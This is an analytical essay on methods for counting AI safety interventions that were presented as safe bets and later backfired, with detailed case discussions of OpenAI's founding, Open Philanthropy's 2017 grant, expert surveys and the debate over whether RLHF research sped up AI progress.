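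Wiblin pressed Karnofsky on whether doubling all safety work at once would also be a coin toss. Karnofsky thought it would do better than 51/49, because noise falls as the sample grows. As a rough illustration, suppose projects are equally important and each independently has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm. With 101 projects, the chance that the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones is about 58%, and with 1,001 it is about 74%. If the projects all rest on one shared assumption, that chance stays at 51%. A supporter can therefore make a strong claim for the field without making it for any single project, so a coder should not apply the field's rating to individual projects.

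In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that research is "robustly valuable" insofar as it aims at deep scientific understanding and high-integrity people carry it out. This is a grade 4 claim with two conditions. A coder who already knows that a project did harm may conclude that the people who ran it lacked integrity, which would make the claim impossible to falsify. Ngo treats criticism of powerful people, when few others dare to make it, as strong evidence of integrity, and a coder could at least look for that before learning the outcome. His own test for a robust strategy is to assume that one is choosing for many people, partly because others may copy the choice. An action that passes all five tests above when one person takes it can still do harm if fifty people take it.

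### Did anyone claim robustness?

A sceptic could object that almost nobody ever presented an action as robustly positive. Muehlhauser withheld the term, and Karnofsky now warns against the idea. The strongest claim in the RLHF passages described earlier is "net positive", and Bai and colleagues made a small-downside claim about safety training that covers only one kind of downside. If supporters called only a handful of interventions robustly good, critics who say that the field's "robustly good" projects keep backfiring are attacking a claim that few people made. Ngo writes that "alignment research" is no longer robustly good under any widespread definition, but his "no longer" is a critic's account of what others believed, so a coder cannot record it as a claim by supporters.

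Karnofsky's 2021 list shows only that the strict class has at least one case. A search limited to explicit wording will probably find too few cases to estimate a stable rate.

The usual reply is that plans and budgets can reveal beliefs people never wrote down. An organisation that spends most of its money on one approach, and nothing on checking whether that approach does harm, seems to treat it as safe, whatever its staff say in public.

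A grant's budget is weak evidence that the funder considered it robustly positive. In Muehlhauser's example, let *q* be the chance that the grant does 100 units of harm. With a 40% chance of 100 units of benefit, its average value is 100 × (0.4 − *q*) units. If the funder requires at least 20 units per $1 million, approving the grant shows only that it put *q* at 20% or less. If it requires 35 units, it put *q* at 5% or less. Approval therefore shows only the most harm the funder could have expected, and that maximum is low only when the funder's standard is high. Outsiders rarely know the standard or the benefit the funder hoped for, and Open Philanthropy was still working out what threshold to use for grants of this kind.

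The funder also spent some of the money on research into which intermediate goals would have a positive impact, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the answer was obvious. Choosing a career in AI doesn't show that someone considers the work robustly positive either, since Karnofsky works on AI full-time while accepting that his ultimate impact may be negative.

Plans are more informative, because they can depend on an assumption that nobody states. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a method that combines Assumption-Based Planning with scenarios and computer modelling to stress-test strategies against many plausible futures. A coder could use a simple version of this by listing the assumptions without which a plan makes no sense and checking whether "this will not do net harm" is one of them. A plan to triple a programme over five years, with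 no review and no condition for stopping, depends on that assumption much more than a one-year trial with a check for side effects. Even so, the planners may have left out the review because they were rushed, or kept their stopping conditions private.

Evidence from plans should go in its own column and come only from documents that predate the outcome. It can help classify cases where supporters didn't say how confident they were, but it should never override doubts they expressed. For the main count, "clearly positive" is a sensible minimum, because a donor who hears that a project is clearly worth pursuing will reasonably take it for a safe bet. The stricter class, starting at "robustly positive", can go beside it with the number of cases given, so that readers can see when a rate is based on only four.

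## Whose view counts, and at what date

"It was thought to be safe" leaves out who thought so and when. In December 2015, OpenAI's founders argued that advanced AI should be open to everyone. Open Philanthropy, which agreed in 2017 to give OpenAI $30 million, had disagreed with that emphasis when OpenAI launched. In a 2023 survey, most experts wanted AI companies not to open-source powerful models unless they could show it was safe. A coder recording whether people considered openness safe could answer yes or no, depending on whose view counts and from which year.

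### Four possible holders

The holder of a claim is the person or group whose view decides whether an intervention enters the reference class. The loosest rule accepts any named advocate as the holder, so one person who publicly called the intervention a safe bet is enough. This makes the class large but favours famous interventions, because more people comment on them. If each commentator independently has a 5% chance of calling an intervention a safe bet, one with 10 commentators has a 40% chance of entering the class, and one with 50 has a 92% chance. A critic of the field can also nearly always find one enthusiast to quote.

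Another rule uses the actor's own stated case for the action, such as a founding announcement or the introduction to a paper. Most actions have one, and the coder doesn't have to decide which outsiders are important. But the people who go ahead with a project tend to be those who think most highly of it. Suppose five groups consider the same slightly harmful project, and each misjudges its value by a different amount. The group that overrates it most is the most likely to act, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. That group's overestimate then becomes the stated case for the project. So backfires will probably be more common among actions selected by this rule than among actions that outsiders also vouched for.

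One reason to use major funders' views is that they have usually compared a project with other uses of the money. But a class based on those views reflects the tastes of a few organisations and leaves out work that companies paid for themselves. Funders also explain some grants much more fully than others. For example, Open Philanthropy said it wrote about the OpenAI grant largely because of its size and unusual structure.

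The strictest rule counts an action only if a majority of surveyed experts supported it. This rule depends least on one person's enthusiasm, but it excludes any action that no survey covered, and surveys tend to ask about broad practices instead of particular projects. It also favours conventional ideas over unusual ones.

### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founding is a useful test if it counts as a single decision, separate from what the organisation did later. OpenAI (2015) announced its launch on 11 December as a non-profit research company, with $1 billion in commitments from donors. The founders wrote that human-level AI could bring great benefits or great damage, and that the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They planned to encourage their researchers to publish and to share any patents. They called the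 outcome uncertain but believed the goal and structure were right.

That is "net positive" on the claim-strength scale. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quotes the journalist Steven Levy's interview with the co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Levy asked whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He thought a single dominant AI would be worse, because nothing could counter it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

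A generous coder could read this as an argument that the benefits clearly outweigh a named danger and code it as "clearly positive", the minimum for the main count. A strict coder would point out that Musk said only that having many AIs was "probably" good, and would leave the founding out. So whether the class includes one of the field's most disputed actions depends on how the coder reads a few sentences in an interview.

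Objections came within days. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, asked who would get to define a good outcome for all, in remarks of 15 December quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). Two days later, Alexander published an essay imagining a race between a careful developer, which tests an AI until it is safe, and a careless one, which doesn't. The careful developer is slower, so it can win only with a head start. If it publishes everything it learns, the careless developer can copy the design and switch it on while the careful one is still testing.

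Alexander granted that openness would stop anyone from monopolising AI if progress was slow and AI was easy to control, but he thought governments and competitors could probably cope with a monopolist in that case. If progress was fast and control was hard, he thought openness could be catastrophic. He also hoped the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't.

### The grant of 2017

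Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another board member. Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was likely to be beneficial in itself, but the case for the grant depended on this partnership. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if someone developed transformative AI within about 20 years, and wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety.

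Open Philanthropy's stated reasons amount to "net positive". It described itself as willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact. It thought distributing AI broadly might reduce the risks or increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure. It also planned to review after three years whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

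The grant write-up listed Alexander's essay among its sources, so the funder knew of the objection to openness. But the write-up didn't discuss whether strengthening a second leading AI company would intensify a race. Ben Hoffman argued that it would in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, published soon after the grant. He reasoned that DeepMind, then the clear leader, could pause and check its work as long as nobody was close behind, but a credible rival would make both companies hurry. He also claimed to have found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI "as conceived" was a good idea. That is some evidence against a consensus in OpenAI's favour, but it comes from a critic's conversations, and OpenAI's own staff presumably disagreed.

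The table applies the four rules to both actions.

| Whose view counts | Founding, December 2015 | Grant, March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Any named advocate | The founders: "net positive", or "clearly positive" on a generous reading of Altman | Open Philanthropy: "net positive" |
| The actor | The same people and grades | Open Philanthropy again, since making the grant was its own action |
| A major funder | Altman and Musk again, since both were also donors | Open Philanthropy again |
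| A majority of surveyed experts | No known survey | No known survey |

The first three rules rely on the views of the same few people. The actor and funder may not be independent even when they are different organisations. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and said that OpenAI staff had reviewed its account of the grant before publication. A coder shouldn't treat the two organisations' approval as two separate opinions, although these ties don't show that the grant was a mistake.

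The grant doesn't show what the grantmaker thought of the founding either. It was made 15 months later and bought a board seat, which wasn't available in 2015.

The actor's own case is the most practical rule for the main count because it covers the most actions and requires the fewest judgements about who matters. The resulting rate is how often people were wrong when they vouched for their own projects, which is useful to a funder reading a confident application. A funder who wants to check its own record should use the funder rule, even if that leaves only a few cases. Coders can record all four views in separate columns so nobody has to repeat the work to get a different rate.

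### Actions that people disputed from the start

One might object that OpenAI's founding can't belong in a class of supposed safe bets, because well-informed people called it dangerous within a week. The objection is strongest for the strict "robustly positive" class, because the founding looked bad under Alexander's worldview.

The class contains actions that supporters *presented* as safe bets, whether or not they were right. A funder would want to check confident claims made despite a published objection. Excluding disputed actions would also be easy to abuse. After a backfire, supporters could look for one early critic and argue that the project had always been controversial. Nobody has much reason to look for early critics of a success, so the exclusions would mostly remove failures and lower the backfire rate.

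Disputed actions should therefore stay in the reference class, with a note that someone objected. To count, an objection should describe a way the action could do harm. Alexander's does, while Lin's question about who defines a good outcome is closer to a complaint about legitimacy. Suppose critics had published such objections to 20 of the 60 invented interventions before the outcomes, and that four of the six backfires were among those 20. The backfire rate would be 20% for disputed actions and 5% for the rest, a good reason to take early objections seriously. The comparison is fair only if coders search equally hard for objections to every action.

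Sometimes the dispute is about part of an action. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) separated different kinds of openness. According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly positive, while openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race. In August 2016, Krakovna's *Clopen AI* reported disagreement about openness within and outside the AI safety community. Alexander's objection would not automatically apply to a lab that had published only its safety methods.

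### What expert surveys asked

Surveys seem to be the best way to establish what people thought at a given date, because they have specific questions and known respondents. But the available surveys didn't include a question about whether an action was robustly positive.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 responded. One question asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. Feelings about funding depend on more than whether a goal is good. A respondent might oppose funding a harmless goal because it would achieve little, or support funding a risky one because the possible benefit is large. Rethink Priorities also defined an intermediate goal as less specific than an intervention, so someone who approves of a goal may not approve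 of every project that pursues it.

The survey is valuable because it dates from the weeks around the release of ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities later stopped requiring people to request access to the results, but it still expects readers to follow a policy on sharing them. Anyone building a public dataset should check that policy before including answers from the survey.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to take a survey, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The experts rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. AGI labs here are companies such as OpenAI that aim to build AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Every statement had a positive average, and the average across all 50 was 1.39.

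A statement can have a positive average score without majority support. The statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models averaged 0.4. About 13% disagreed, 29% neither agreed nor disagreed and 16% didn't know, which leaves about 42% in favour.

A high average doesn't show that a practice is robustly positive. If nine people strongly agree that labs should do something and one strongly disagrees, the average is 1.6, well above the survey's overall figure. But the practice is not robustly positive if the tenth person holds a plausible worldview on which it does harm. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so the dissenters might have thought a practice harmful, impractical or unnecessary. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. It is easy to agree that labs should commission outside audits of their models before anyone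 has said who the auditors are and what they may see.

The results also depend on who answered. Respondents from AGI labs averaged 1.54, and academics averaged 1.16. Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy both took part, so the experts' view and the funder's view overlap here as well.

In a third survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 of 303 invited experts judged in August 2024 whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Agreement on a measure could differ greatly between risks. For filtering a model's inputs and outputs, it ranged from 51% to 84%.

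The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. These assumptions rule out many ways a measure could backfire, such as a careless audit that gives false reassurance. The question also concerned one risk at a time, so someone could agree that a measure reduces bias while believing that it makes something else worse. Uuk and colleagues caution that agreeing doesn't necessarily mean endorsing the measure's adoption.

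The survey results on audits show how much the answer depends on the question asked. In the 2023 survey, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models. In 2024, between 62% and 87% agreed that such audits would effectively reduce each risk. Some of the difference may come from the different experts and dates, but people can also support a precaution without being sure that it works. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about priorities in AI reliability and security research. A project can deserve high priority, meaning it should be done before other work, even if it is risky.

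Agreement among surveyed experts can support grading an intervention "worth trying" or, if the survey question is suitably worded, "net positive". To identify safe bets, a survey would have to describe a particular action and ask each expert how likely it was to do net harm, and on which plausible views it would do so.

### When views change

Supporters sometimes withdraw a claim before any harm appears. Suppose a lab publishes a dataset in 2020 and calls it clearly safe to share. The lab retracts the claim in 2021, and someone misuses the data in 2022. The release stays in the reference class because the lab was vouching for the data's safety when it made the irreversible decision to publish. If a retraction removed the case, supporters could withdraw their claims at the first sign of trouble, and the class would lose its failures.

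Raters need to judge a continuing programme one renewal at a time. If a funder publishes a new justification for each annual renewal and stops calling the programme safe in 2021, the 2020 renewal belongs in the reference class and the 2022 renewal doesn't. Raters then have to work out which year's spending caused any harm.

Claims that first appear after the outcome should never count. People who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected, and they have reputations to protect. Suppose the supporters of 15 other successful projects now say that these had always looked safe. Adding them to the invented class of 60 lowers the backfire rate from 10% to 8%. If critics instead add five failures that nobody had vouched for in advance, the rate rises to 11 in 65, or about 17%.

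People can also come to oppose a whole type of action. Altman said in 2015 that even AI beyond human intelligence would be open source and usable by everyone. In the 2023 survey, the statement that labs should not open-source powerful models without showing that doing so was safe enough averaged 1.3, with about 14% disagreeing. Each release should be classified by the opinions held at the time, so the 2023 answers are no reason to remove a 2015 decision from the class. Nor do Altman's 2015 remarks justify including a model that another company released in 2024.

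### A rule for dates

"Before the outcome" is too vague for an action whose effects arrive over many years. OpenAI's founding had visible results in 2016 and was still having them a decade later. A workable rule ties the evidence to the action instead:

1. Record the date of the decision, or of its announcement if the decision date is unknown.
2. Accept only claims that were public within 90 days of that date and before the first evidence of the outcome.
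3. Use the earliest archived copy of each document, and note any later changes to its wording.
4. Date survey opinions by when people answered, since publication may come months later.
5. Put private documents in a separate column, even if their authors wrote them in time.

The 90-day window includes explanations published shortly after a decision. The number is arbitrary, so the researcher has to fix it before looking at cases. For OpenAI's founding, the window closes on 10 March 2016. Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defends open-source AI against Alexander's essay, appeared on 16 March, six days too late. Under the any-advocate rule, a longer window could let in a supporter like him, although he was defending openness in general, not OpenAI specifically.

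Archived copies matter because online documents change. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy of the launch announcement for the Future of Life Institute. In that copy, the founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". With that word, the founders endorsed only safe openness, a much weaker commitment. Alexander's quotation from the announcement also lacks the word, but he may have edited it later. The opening of his essay on his blog now differs from both the copy that the Future of Life Institute ran and the words an early commenter quoted.

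Willison (2024) posted an extract from an early email by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". The email suggests that at least one founder had more doubts about openness than the public announcement conveyed. That shouldn't change the grade of the public claim, because outsiders had to rely on that claim when deciding whether to support OpenAI. The people who release old emails also choose which ones to show.

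## When an intervention counts as having backfired

A coder can check whether OpenAI's founders called their project a safe bet by reading what they wrote in 2015, but a rater judging whether the project did harm has to compare the actual world with a hypothetical one without it. People who agree on most of the facts about RLHF still disagree about whether it made the world safer. They have argued about it in unusual detail, which makes it a good case for testing a definition of backfire.

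### What a negative verdict requires

Let *D* again be the difference an intervention made. The intervention backfired if *D* is below zero. To work that out, a rater has to choose a comparison, a time horizon and a standard of value, then add up all the effects.

The world without the intervention includes what other people would have done. If a rival lab would have published the same method six months later, the intervention made the method available six months sooner. It is less obvious what to assume about the team itself, which would presumably have done something else. Suppose its project prevented 5 units of harm and its second choice would have prevented 8. Compared with the second choice, a useful project looks like a backfire. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo accuses AI safety researchers of "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. A commenter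 raised the same problem, replying that the natural comparison is with doing nothing, because otherwise one could accuse effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) of harming animals because some of them work on other causes.

The main verdict on whether an intervention backfired should leave out whatever the team gave up to pursue it, which can go in a separate column. But if the intervention draws other people away from better work, for example by making a weak method look promising, that counts as one of its effects.

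An intervention can have a bad side effect without having backfired. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, and produced much more toxic text when asked for it. But on tasks that required sticking to information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful. Quoting only the result on requests for toxic text could make a mostly successful project look like a failure.

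The balance may also depend on when the rater stops counting. A safety method could prevent embarrassing failures for three years and then contribute to a commercial race that does more harm than those failures would have done. The rater should judge the method over the same period that its supporters' claim covers. Many supporters of RLHF were thinking about AI systems that don't exist yet, so any verdict on it today is provisional and should be dated.

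Some of the harms on Schmied's list depend on contested values. If rule by a few people armed with AI would be worse than rule by AI, then work that keeps AI under human control could make the future worse. If AI systems can suffer, some ways of controlling them could hurt them. A rater who holds such a view may think an intervention did terrible harm, but the intervention backfired only if the outcome was bad by the standard its supporters gave.

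Supporters of an intervention sometimes give two standards for judging it. The InstructGPT team wanted models to do what users intend, and by that standard they succeeded. The 2017 RLHF paper also mentions broader worries about misaligned AI, and a method that makes chatbots pleasant but brings dangerous AI closer could fail by that standard. Raters should base the main verdict on the broader standard, because it is what makes the work an AI safety intervention, and record the verdict under the narrower one beside it.

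### Outcomes that people confuse with backfiring

Suppose a lab publishes a filter that stops AI models from answering dangerous questions. The table shows four ways this could turn out.

| Outcome | What happened | Backfire? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | No company used the filter | No |
| Good but costly | It stopped dangerous answers but also blocked many harmless questions | No, if the danger it prevented outweighs the nuisance |
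| Bad bet that turned out well | Experts warned that attackers would study it and learn to beat similar filters, but none did, and it stopped dangerous answers | No |
| Backfired | Attackers did study it, and more dangerous answers got out than would have without it | Yes |

Critics often confuse the last two rows, because evidence that people reasoned badly feels like evidence that they did harm. Recklessness doesn't show how a project turned out, though it is a good reason to distrust the same person's next one.

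### Christiano's defence and Habryka's reply

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after the launch of ChatGPT. He wrote that he had never expected RLHF to be enough, because people can't easily judge the consequences of what a very capable system does, and such a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought learning from such judgements was impractical. He expected that building RLHF, the simpler method, would show it could be done and give researchers real failures to study.

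He thought the harm was small. He believed that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it once it became valuable. He also argued that holding it back would create an "overhang". People would underestimate AI's abilities and invest less for a while, and then progress would be faster and more abrupt when they realised their mistake. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

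Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's post appeared, commented that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good dialogue. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had built an assistant for ordinary users, made it easy to access, and released it when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

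The gap between Habryka and Christiano narrowed when they gave numerical estimates. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he would probably agree. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building human-level AI.

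Half of Habryka's figure is a speed-up from RLHF of at least four to eight weeks through ChatGPT alone. If Christiano is right about supervised training, RLHF contributed almost none of the speed-up. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF.

Even "without RLHF" has more than one meaning. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that human reviewers had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. But some people count the earlier method as RLHF too, because it also learns from human ratings. By their definition, a world without RLHF has neither model, so comparing the two can't show how much RLHF contributed.

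In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so erratically that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He was relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF. A further reply attributed the behaviour to poor training, because Sydney repeated itself a lot while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither of those used RLHF in the narrow sense. Sydney alone can't show whether the choice of method or its poor execution caused the problems.

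### What the InstructGPT result shows

Ngo returned to the argument in August 2026 in *What just happened?*, where he called Christiano's reasoning "very suspect". He cited the finding that labellers preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion, which he described as having received supervised training. If RLHF were worth more than a hundredfold increase in size even compared with supervised training, ChatGPT could hardly have done as well without RLHF.

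However, Ouyang and colleagues state the finding for plain GPT-3, which had received neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF. They also trained a supervised model with 175 billion parameters and used it as the baseline in the chart that Ngo cites, which may explain the confusion. For Christiano's claim, the relevant comparison is between InstructGPT and the supervised model, and labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. RLHF therefore did improve on supervised training, but by less than the famous comparison suggests. The 73% preference also doesn't show whether a supervised ChatGPT would have excited the public less.

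Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, also objected that InstructGPT had probably become better at pleasing labellers than at helping people in general, because OpenAI had trained it on labellers' preferences. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much. When a commenter on the essay pressed him, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

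Ouyang and colleagues checked for one version of this problem and found that labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those they were trained on. InstructGPT had therefore not simply learned the quirks of particular people. Its answers may still have suited the paid labellers, who were judging answers to other people's questions, better than the customers who had asked those questions.

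Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said of Sparrow that the raw models were not very compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. Hassabis was comparing RLHF with no such training, so his remark has the same weakness as the comparison with plain GPT-3. The evidence makes it likely that RLHF improved ChatGPT and brought in some investment sooner, but does not establish whether it did so by a few days or a couple of months.

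### Marks's objection and Ngo's answer

Ngo also doubts the benefits. Supporters had justified RLHF as a first step towards methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and he wrote that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. Christiano had already conceded part of this in 2023. He had expected the follow-up methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have worked on other things while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. He considered this the most compelling argument against his impact. By itself, though, it would show only that early RLHF did less good than hoped, not that it did harm.

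Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on such supervision methods, replied to Ngo that the history might persuade him to change careers, because he follows much the same policy as Christiano did and should stop if it made things worse. He agreed that many of Ngo's examples had made AI more profitable and sped up progress. But Ngo seemed to assume the benefits were close to nothing, and Marks wanted to see them weighed. He wrote that today's AI systems could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, and that they produce readable text that roughly follows their reasoning. They also could have turned out nearly useless for tasks a computer can't score, including much of safety research, but didn't. Marks thought safety work had helped bring about many of these outcomes.

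Ngo answered that weighing the benefits would require judging counterfactuals that nobody can judge reliably. He accepted that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck. Another commenter told him that the size of the harm ought to matter if he wanted to discredit a whole approach. Ngo replied that his main charge was that people had rationalised work that drove a large share of AI progress. He wanted the community to treat appeals to hard-to-judge counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making them had shown a lot of integrity. The commenter preferred a community in which people honestly try to work out what would have happened, even if some fool themselves.

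Ngo's essay concludes only that the work on RLHF sped up AI and that the reasoning behind it was poor, though a coder in a hurry might record this as a negative verdict on RLHF. When someone pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had praised a follow-up paper on using RLHF for summaries, Ngo said this moved him a bit towards seeing the work as "a reasonable bet at the time". That could improve a coder's opinion of the researchers, but it doesn't affect whether RLHF backfired.

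Ngo's proposed default would also weaken his own side's argument, because "RLHF sped up AI" is a claim about a world without RLHF. A rater can insist on using the same counterfactual for benefits and harms. If another lab would have developed RLHF a year later, RLHF's inventors caused one year of its benefits and harms, so they can't take credit for the benefits while treating the harms as inevitable. Christiano's position passes this test as long as having RLHF early helped safety more than it hastened dangerous AI.

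### Whether faster progress is worse

Even if RLHF brought advanced AI forward by eight weeks, it would have backfired only if those eight weeks did more harm than the research did good.

The overhang argument challenges the common assumption in AI safety that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. One commenter on *What just happened?* focused on how quickly AI improves once it is close to being dangerous, when safety research and political action become easiest. If AI reaches that stage sooner, less computing hardware will exist by then, so progress from that point will be slower and people will have longer to react.

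Ngo objected that people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they happened to be working on. He added that many safety researchers now think AI could soon improve its own software very quickly without new hardware, in which case earlier progress has only brought that moment closer. The commenter replied that even this rapid improvement would be slower with less hardware. Another commenter pointed out that it now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware investment, which would make the past few years about the worst time to have sped up AI progress.

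The table uses invented numbers, including 6 units of safety benefit from RLHF, to show how the premises combine. It compares a speed-up close to Christiano's estimate with one at the upper end of the range derived from Habryka's.

| Harm done by each week of speed-up | AI arrives half a week sooner | AI arrives eight weeks sooner |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | +6 |
| 1 unit | +5.5 | −2 |
| 20 units | −4 | −154 |

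The size of the speed-up, which much of the debate was about, determines whether RLHF counts as positive or negative only in the middle row. On either estimate, someone who thinks speed is harmless will call RLHF positive, and someone who thinks each week of speed-up is very harmful will call it negative.

### When solving a problem speeds deployment

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives a general reason why useful safety work might do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment before it is solved, and illegible if they would probably overlook it. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to deployment, so powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time to work on illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even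 negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

RLHF is an obvious candidate for this kind of harm because it addresses very legible problems, such as a chatbot that insults customers. Dai mentions the RLHF debate and answers on Christiano's behalf that solving a legible problem can build the knowledge and skills needed for a less legible one. One commenter thought the damage was more direct. In his experience, people who make progress on legible problems often make illegible ones worse, and RLHF was his central example. If he is right, RLHF could have backfired even if faster progress is harmless.

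Others doubted that legible problems delay deployment. One of them noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy despite a problem, solving it doesn't make them deploy sooner. Replying to a similar objection, Dai said the argument still holds for any problems that do delay deployment.

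That version is more defensible, but it requires a rater to show that RLHF fixed such a problem. Habryka and Christiano disagreed about this in 2023. Habryka thought the biggest obstacle for earlier chatbots was the difficulty of controlling what they said, including controversial remarks, which would mean that RLHF removed the obstacle to deployment. Christiano thought the underlying models had been much too weak, which would mean that better models deserve most of the credit.

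Dai also pointed out that work on a problem can quickly go from good to bad if the problem becomes legible while others stay illegible. A funder might renew a programme on an obscure problem every year, even after the problem becomes a standard item on every company's checklist in 2021. If Dai is right, the early renewals may have helped and the later ones done harm. Because raters judge each renewal separately, they can record when and why the renewals became harmful. They can also distinguish this programme, whose funder needed a rule for when to stop, from one that did harm from the first year and should never have been funded.

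A single act, such as publishing a paper, can't change from helpful to harmful in this way because it has only one total effect. If a paper from 2017 did only good until companies built harmful products on it in 2022, that harm is part of the paper's total effect. Raters in 2021 and 2023 might judge the paper differently, but only because the later raters could see more of its consequences.

### If nobody can judge the counterfactual

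Ngo's answer to Marks could be an objection to any count of backfires. If nobody can say what would have happened without RLHF, we cannot know whether it backfired, and the same is true of other interventions with long-term, complicated effects. The number of backfires would then be unknown, so we could not calculate a backfire rate.

This objection is serious, but some counterfactuals are easier to estimate than others. A rater can learn how RLHF changed a model's answers by comparing them with those of a model trained without it, as OpenAI's labellers did. RLHF's effect on investment is harder to estimate, though Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of ChatGPT's effect were within a factor of about five of each other. Only the last step, judging whether getting AI earlier makes the world better or worse, seems out of reach at present. That step may not be needed to judge an intervention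 with short-range effects, such as a reporting rule that companies evade by keeping fewer records.

When the verdict on an intervention depends on the rater's worldview, raters can state that worldview as a condition. Two people who disagree about whether speed is harmful can both accept that "if each week of speed-up does a lot of harm, RLHF backfired." A count would then report one rate for each worldview, which is more informative than no rate, even for a reader who doesn't know which worldview is right. In the invented class of 60, for example, 15 interventions might have backfired if faster AI is bad, but only four if it is neutral.

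Raters can sometimes decide which worldview to use from what a project's supporters said. Ngo describes the community's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities. One commenter on his essay thought it very unclear whether safety researchers had made things worse overall, but fairly plausible that they had worked against that narrower aim. If a project's supporters gave that aim as their standard, raters can judge the project by it without deciding whether faster capabilities progress is bad in general.

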